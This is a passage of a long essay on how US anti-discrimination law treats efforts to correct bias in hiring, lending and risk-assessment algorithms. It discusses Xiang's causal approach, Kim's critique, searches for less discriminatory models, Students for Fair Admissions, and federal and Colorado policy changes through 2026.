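Ho and Xiang find a firmer legal basis in government contracting cases, where courts have sometimes allowed explicit numerical preferences, such as letting a minority-owned firm win a contract with a higher bid. To justify such preferences, the government needs a "strong basis in evidence", the same phrase as in *Ricci*. It usually commissions a study comparing minority-owned firms' share of qualified businesses with their share of contracts. When a federal appeals court struck down such a Defense Department programme, it objected to the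 quality of the studies, not to the use of different thresholds.

Under this approach, the size of an institution's correction should match the effect of its own discrimination. Ho and Xiang apply the idea to the University of Michigan's 20-point bonus. If the university had shown that its past practices, such as preferences for the children of alumni, put minority applicants at a 20-point disadvantage on average, it would have had an empirical basis for the bonus. The approach would also give developers a reason to correct by one amount rather than another, which most fairness methods do not provide.

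The approach leaves a lot of bias uncorrected, as Ho and Xiang admit. An agency that trained a hiring model on a technology company's records would inherit the company's bias but struggle to show its own responsibility. An agency with no documented history of discrimination might be unable to act at all, even if it tested its model before release and found bias. Ho and Xiang hope that courts will read responsibility broadly. In *Croson* (1989), another contracting case, the Supreme Court suggested that a city could act if it had been a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market. Ho and Xiang also warn that the doctrine is unstable.

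### Why Xiang rejects the alternatives

Xiang regards group fairness as too close to racial balancing. Statistical parity in a risk tool would fix in advance the shares of Black and white defendants rated as high risk, much like a quota. Equalising error rates looks less like a quota, but the rates usually differ because base rates do (the point of the impossibility theorem), so Xiang thinks equalising them could raise the same suspicion.

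Group metrics can also miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and half of each group would reoffend. A tool that detained every Black man and every white woman and released everyone else would have equal error rates by race and by sex. Comparing all four subgroups would reveal the discrimination, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 subgroups, and few datasets have enough people in each. A causal analysis of combined traits also needs data on these small subgroups.

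Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar outcomes. Similarity is hard to measure, because a measure built from grades and test scores inherits their biases. Some researchers therefore ask people to judge which individuals are alike. Those judges can account for heavy policing only if they know someone's race or neighbourhood. Xiang argues that judges who do this are rebalancing the groups mentally, in a way nobody can inspect.

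Xiang also distances the proposal from existing work on counterfactual fairness. In one common version, a developer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, decides which paths from race to the outcome are unacceptable, and removes their influence. A path is usually acceptable if it runs through a "resolving variable", a factor that is a legitimate basis for the decision. Test scores might qualify in school admissions, unless one thinks they understate the ability of minority pupils. Xiang expects judges to be sceptical of developers who make such choices, because whether a causal link is illegal is a legal question.

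But the promotion example involves the same kind of choice, because holding reviews fixed treats them as a resolving variable without calling them one. Rahmattalabi and Xiang later proposed taking as given whatever was settled before the decision-maker perceived the trait. If the managers knew an employee's sex when they wrote the review, the review counts as given only if the analysis starts at the promotion decision, and someone has to justify starting there.

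The example is also awkward for Xiang's criticism of methods that use protected attributes only in training. Xiang objects that these methods rely on proxies, and that a court suspicious of data on race would have no reason to accept its use in training just because the finished model doesn't use it. Yet the company in the example uses sex to rewrite its training data so that the algorithm doesn't have to consider sex afterwards.

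The relabelling avoids the objection about proxies. Once the records show women promoted at the same rates as men, sex no longer predicts promotion among people with the same reviews, so proxies for sex don't improve the algorithm's predictions. The legal objection still applies. The company's best defence would be that it measured its own managers' discrimination and corrected only that, but this defence depends on why the company used the data rather than when.

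### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some critics reject the causal model of discrimination altogether. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that slavery, segregation and exclusion created race as a social category, and that skin colour and names are only signs of it. Anyone who imagines changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same confuses the signs with the category. On this view, recognising discrimination requires an account of what race is and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly in light of it.

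Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument about sex. A standard example in causal inference is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university admitted 44 percent of male applicants but only 35 percent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. In a causal diagram of this case, one arrow runs from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, and the analyst assumes that either could change without affecting the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, an analyst who removes them is no longer studying sex.

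Xiang cites both papers in a footnote and answers that courts should examine the assumptions behind a counterfactual. Using perceived traits offers another reply, since the company's managers could have believed something different about an employee without her whole life being different. Rahmattalabi and Xiang add that the analyst must specify what creates the perception. A name and a zip code may both suggest race but have different effects, and an analysis that combines them yields an average of those effects.

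Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that an analyst cannot switch a perception of race as if it were a single belief, because it brings in expectations about income, neighbourhood and criminal record that change the meaning of everything else in a file. For example, a prosecutor might compare a Black and a white arrestee, neither with any earlier arrests. If the prosecutor knows that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, the Black arrestee's clean record is more surprising. The two arrestees then have matching records but differ in how surprising those records are, and deciding which of these should count is a moral choice.

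This objection is strong against the idea that a causal test is neutral, but weaker against the promotion example. If the law already requires a company to treat men and women with the same reviews alike, a statistician can estimate how far the company failed to do so, and Xiang can say openly that the moral choice comes from the law. The objection is more serious for arrest records, where people disagree about whether five arrests should count equally against everyone. A statistician using Xiang's method can state the disputed point as an assumption, but a judge still has to resolve the disagreement.

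Other researchers have looked for a middle position. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes proposals to treat race as a bundle of separate factors, or to study things people can change, such as education and socioeconomic status. That may suit research on inequality better than litigation, because US anti-discrimination law generally does not protect people on the basis of class. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) questions the premise, which it finds on both sides, that a causal effect of race requires holding everything else equal.

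Even analysts who accept causal models may disagree about which one is right. *Causal Humility* (2026) warns that causal claims about fairness depend more than statistical ones on a valid account of how the data arose. In one comparison in *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), women were 15 percentage points less likely than men to reach a given score under one causal model and 3.7 points more likely under another. The paper treats the preference for either model as a normative judgment. In a lawsuit, each side could hire an expert with a different model, and the judge would need some reason beyond the statistics to choose between them.

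## Scholarly responses and changes in the law, 2021 to 2026

Xiang argues that an employer with a biased model faces legal risk if it corrects the model. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks this risk is smaller than many scholars assume. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim argues that courts should first ask whether a particular use of race is discrimination, and apply affirmative action law only if it is. The order matters because, under that law, courts presume a use of race is unlawful until someone justifies it, and few justifications succeed.

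Kim criticises Jason Bent, and Ho and Xiang, for starting with affirmative action law. Kim cites Ho and Xiang's *Affirmative Algorithms* but not Xiang's Tennessee article. The criticism only partly applies to that article. In it, Xiang says that disparate treatment depends on intent, so including a protected attribute in the training data may not count as disparate treatment, especially if the developer used the attribute to counter bias. But when discussing government, Xiang goes straight to compelling interests and narrow tailoring, which is the step Kim wants to postpone.

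### Which corrections count as discrimination

Kim's argument rests on cases in which someone acted with race or sex in mind and the court found no discrimination. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), a man complained that an employer had advertised a post nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants. A federal appeals court ruled that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people is not a legal harm. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), the city had adopted a new promotion exam, and a white candidate who was not promoted relied on *Ricci*. The court rejected the claim even though it accepted that the city may have adopted the exam partly to get more racially balanced results.

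The Buffalo case is fairly similar to that of a developer who replaces a biased model before anyone has relied on its scores. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) makes the related point that dropping a biased model and adopting a new one are separate decisions with different legal requirements, which gives firms some flexibility.

For government, Kim distinguishes awareness of race from racial classification. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Parents Involved* that school boards could consider the racial make-up of neighbourhoods when choosing sites for new schools, and that this was unlikely to trigger strict scrutiny. Such a policy doesn't assign any pupil to a school by race. Kim applies the same distinction to methods of bias mitigation:

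| Method | Example | Kim's view of its legality |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the data | Dropping supervisor ratings that mark down Black employees who are equally productive | Lawful |
| Changing what the model predicts | Predicting chronic illness instead of medical spending | Lawful |
| Using race only in training | Removing variables that contribute to a racial disparity | Lawful if the developer has good reasons to reject each variable; uncertain if software removes them automatically |
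| Using race at prediction time | Letting unstable housing count differently for Black and white defendants | Uncertain, with strong arguments for some uses |
| Forcing proportional outcomes | Selecting the same percentage of top scorers from each racial group | Probably unlawful |

The second row comes from a study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of an algorithm that picked patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The designers had used medical spending to measure need, and Black patients use less care at the same level of need. When the researchers predicted chronic conditions instead, the model remained highly predictive and the disparity shrank substantially. This change did not require adjusting scores by race, although the researchers needed data on race to find the problem.

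Kim's third row weakens the "Goldilocks" argument that keeping race out of the finished model makes a correction lawful. Someone could use data on race during training to find proxies for a racial group and then use them to exclude that group, which would plainly be disparate treatment. Kim suggests that a correction is easier to defend if the developer can explain what was wrong with the data, and harder if the aim appears to be proportional results.

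This test helps Xiang's imaginary company, which rewrote its promotion records to show how managers would have treated women if the women had been men. The company changed the records according to sex, so a court might not see this as ordinary data repair. But the company could explain which past discrimination it was correcting and by how much. Kim doesn't rely on such causal estimates, but the company could use them to give the reasons that Kim expects courts to look for.

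Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by race may also be narrower than it seems. Kim suggests that a model using historical data, such as the facts on a résumé, might not count as an "employment test." Kim still expects courts to be suspicious of adjustments that guarantee fixed proportions.

### Did the correction cost anyone a job?

A white applicant who claims disparate treatment must show a causal link between the consideration of race and the rejection. Xiang would ask how the decision would have changed if the employer had perceived the applicant differently. Kim thinks this is the wrong question for an algorithm, because only its designers can have motives. Kim would instead ask whether the applicant would have got the job if the designers had not considered race.

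Kim argues that this question often has no clear answer, because the designers could have built many equally good models that ranked applicants differently. In research by Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson, removing one person from the training data could change the predictions for others, affecting up to 7 percent of the data. An applicant who would have succeeded under only some of these models can't easily show that they lost a job because of the correction.

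The argument is strongest when a developer considers fairness from the beginning. If a company corrects a finished model, the earlier version is an obvious point of comparison. Bent had proposed removing the fairness constraint to see whose result changes. Xiang's company could run this test on its promotion model and list the men who would have been promoted without the correction. Kim calls the comparison too simple, but a judge might find the list persuasive.

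### *Students for Fair Admissions*

Kim wrote while the Supreme Court was considering two challenges to race-conscious university admissions. In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It held that their goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for judges to measure, and that their racial categories were crude. It also objected that the admissions programs counted race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes, and had no clear end date. Harvard is private, but it must comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act because it receives federal money.

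The decision made much of what Xiang had written about diversity as a compelling interest out of date. Under *Grutter* and *Fisher*, a university could aim for a "critical mass" of minority students, enough that they did not feel isolated. The University of Texas had supported its policy with figures from 2002 showing that more than half of its undergraduate classes of five or more people had no African-American students. Xiang suggested that a public body could use causal inference here too, to ask whether minority students would have felt like tokens if nobody had corrected the admissions algorithm.

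That suggestion is now of little use to a university. A more precise measure of isolation might answer the complaint about vagueness, but not the objection that race counts against some applicants. A fixed numerical target would also look like racial balancing, which earlier cases had forbidden.

The Court still allowed government to remedy specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. This favours Ho and Xiang's approach, which ties a correction to an institution's own past discrimination. But Kim had already pointed out that such an approach is difficult to apply, because under *Washington v. Davis* (1976) a statistical disparity does not prove that government violated the Constitution. A public body would have to find evidence of its own discriminatory purpose, and publishing that evidence would invite lawsuits. One federal appeals court said that such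 a requirement puts public bodies in a dilemma.

The decision's effect on private employers is disputed. The Court interpreted the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI, and did not overrule *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), which allows some voluntary affirmative action under Title VII. In *Weber*, an aluminium company reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who held 1.83 percent of its skilled craft jobs but made up 39 percent of the local labour force. The Court upheld the plan partly because it was temporary and did not require the company to dismiss white workers. However, Justice Gorsuch noted in a 2023 concurrence that Title VI and Title VII use very similar language. Employers can cite *Weber*, but they can't be confident that the present Court would decide it the same way.

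The effect on model design is also uncertain. Kim had predicted that a ruling against the universities would probably be specific to higher education and leave room for race-conscious efforts to remove bias from algorithms. The 2023 decision concerned the race of individual applicants, so it has little direct bearing on repairing data or choosing a better target. But it makes using race at prediction time harder to defend. A model that weights unstable housing differently by race relies on a generalisation about each group, and a court might call that a stereotype even if the statistics support it.

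### Less discriminatory algorithms

If courts become more hostile to race-conscious correction, it matters more whether employers can reduce disparities without treating anyone differently by race. Xiang doubted that plaintiffs could find an equally accurate alternative, and thought finding one might be impossible if the employer already used the best available technique.

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption that there is one best model for a task. They argue that many models can usually perform a task equally well while making different mistakes, and that some will have less disparate impact than others. Xiang had discussed this phenomenon, the Rashomon effect, mainly as a way for developers to hide discrimination.

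Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are suitable. These invented numbers show how two models might perform.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 (45 suitable) | 40 (35 suitable) | 160 of 200 |
| Model B | 50 (40 suitable) | 50 (40 suitable) | 160 of 200 |

Each model selects 100 people, of whom 80 are suitable. Model A selects women at two thirds of the rate for men, while model B selects both at the same rate. An employer that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer B, and might never build it.

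The room for improvement depends on how many mistakes a model makes. A model's selection rate for a group can differ from the recorded share of suitable people by at most its error rate for that group, since each mistake adds or removes one person. If half the group is recorded as suitable, a model with a 20 percent error rate could select anywhere from 30 to 70 percent of the group, while one with a 2 percent error rate could select only 48 to 52 percent. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but say that models in areas covered by civil rights law often have high error rates as well as large disparities.

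They also give the example of an independent monitor of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. The monitor found models that had less disparate impact than the original and performed comparably, even though it did not explore every stage of model development.

This is good evidence against Xiang's general pessimism, since a plaintiff needs only a less discriminatory model, not the least discriminatory one. But it doesn't fully address Xiang's hiring example, in which the performance reviews may be biased. Suppose managers gave good reviews to 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women who did equally good work. A model that predicts reviews with a 2 percent error rate in each group must select at least 48 percent of men and at most 32 percent of women. No equally accurate model can eliminate the gap between men and women, so the plaintiff would still have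 to challenge the reviews.

Plaintiffs rarely have the data and expertise to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for them before using a model with a disparate impact, and to adopt what they find. Developers already compare many versions of a model for accuracy, so also comparing their disparities should add little work.

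The legal basis for such a duty is arguable. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer could prove business necessity only if there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court described the alternative as something for the plaintiff to show, and that became the standard approach. Under federal guidelines from 1978, however, employers were to make a reasonable search for such alternatives when they validated a hiring test.

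In 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision that had made these cases harder to win. Black and colleagues read this history as leaving room to consider alternatives when the employer tries to prove business necessity. A court could accept that reading only by departing from the usual division of the three steps.

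A successful search could also help with the dilemma that *Ricci* creates. The employer in Xiang's example seemed to lack the strong evidence of liability that the decision requires. If the employer finds an equally accurate filter that rejects fewer women, keeping the old one becomes much harder to defend against a disparate impact claim. That finding could therefore justify the correction.

Kim's argument suggests that the employer may not need this justification, because it can choose the new filter before applying it to anyone and then use it on everyone alike. But the employer still relies on data about protected attributes to make the choice, and does so to reduce a disparity. A strict version of the anti-classification principle could treat that as discrimination, and the federal government made a similar argument in court in 2026.

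### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". It directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). The order says that equal treatment guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes".

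The order cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. But the order does change the incentives in Xiang's dilemma. An employer has a reason to correct a biased model under disparate impact law, but a reason to hesitate under disparate treatment law. If agencies stop enforcing disparate impact law and continue to enforce disparate treatment law, a cautious employer is more likely to leave the model unchanged.

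In March 2023, HUD restored its 2013 rule on disparate impact in housing, but in January 2026 it proposed to rescind the rule, citing the executive order (HUD, 2026). The proposal would remove HUD's test for disparate impact cases altogether, so it does not revive the 2019 defence for algorithms.

HUD said courts should decide whether and how disparate impact doctrine applies, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). HUD did not declare disparate impact claims invalid, and *Inclusive Communities*, which recognised them under the Fair Housing Act, remains binding precedent. The rescission was still only a proposal on 27 April 2026, when Lehman discussed its likely effects in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact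 Framework Under the Fair Housing* describes the proposal as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact rules.

### Colorado's law and the federal challenge

Colorado's 2024 AI Act imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" systems and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court in Denver. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported.

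The Justice Department claimed that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause in two ways: it made companies prevent unintentional disparities, and it exempted some discrimination intended to advance diversity. The first claim relied on the same technical point as Xiang's article. In a passage of the complaint quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the Department argued that the duty in effect "requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build and use models. Xiang had offered this as a reason for the law to permit such use, whereas the Department offered it as a reason to strike down the duty.

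The complaint also argued that in hiring and admissions, making a model more favourable to one group necessarily makes it less favourable to another, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*. This argument resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Students for Fair Admissions*. It is true of group totals when the number of places is fixed, but that doesn't make every correction discriminatory. Advertising a job more widely can also reduce one group's share of the places, and the court in *Duffy* found nothing unlawful in that. A company could have complied with at least part of Colorado's duty by repairing data or choosing among equally accurate models, without giving anyone extra points for race.

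Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect, when Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The new statute drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also omits the bias audits and the diversity provision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). With both of its main targets gone, the federal challenge became much less likely to produce a ruling on whether bias mitigation is itself discrimination. Even a ruling on the old Act would have concerned a state's power to require mitigation, without settling whether a company may choose to do it.

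The new law focuses on transparency when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people, such as those in financial services and healthcare. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

Companies will still have reasons to look for bias. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the statute prevents developers and the companies that use their systems from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. Goodwin expects this may encourage them to keep doing the impact assessments that the law no longer requires. To compare outcomes across groups, they would need the data on race and sex that many companies have been afraid to collect.
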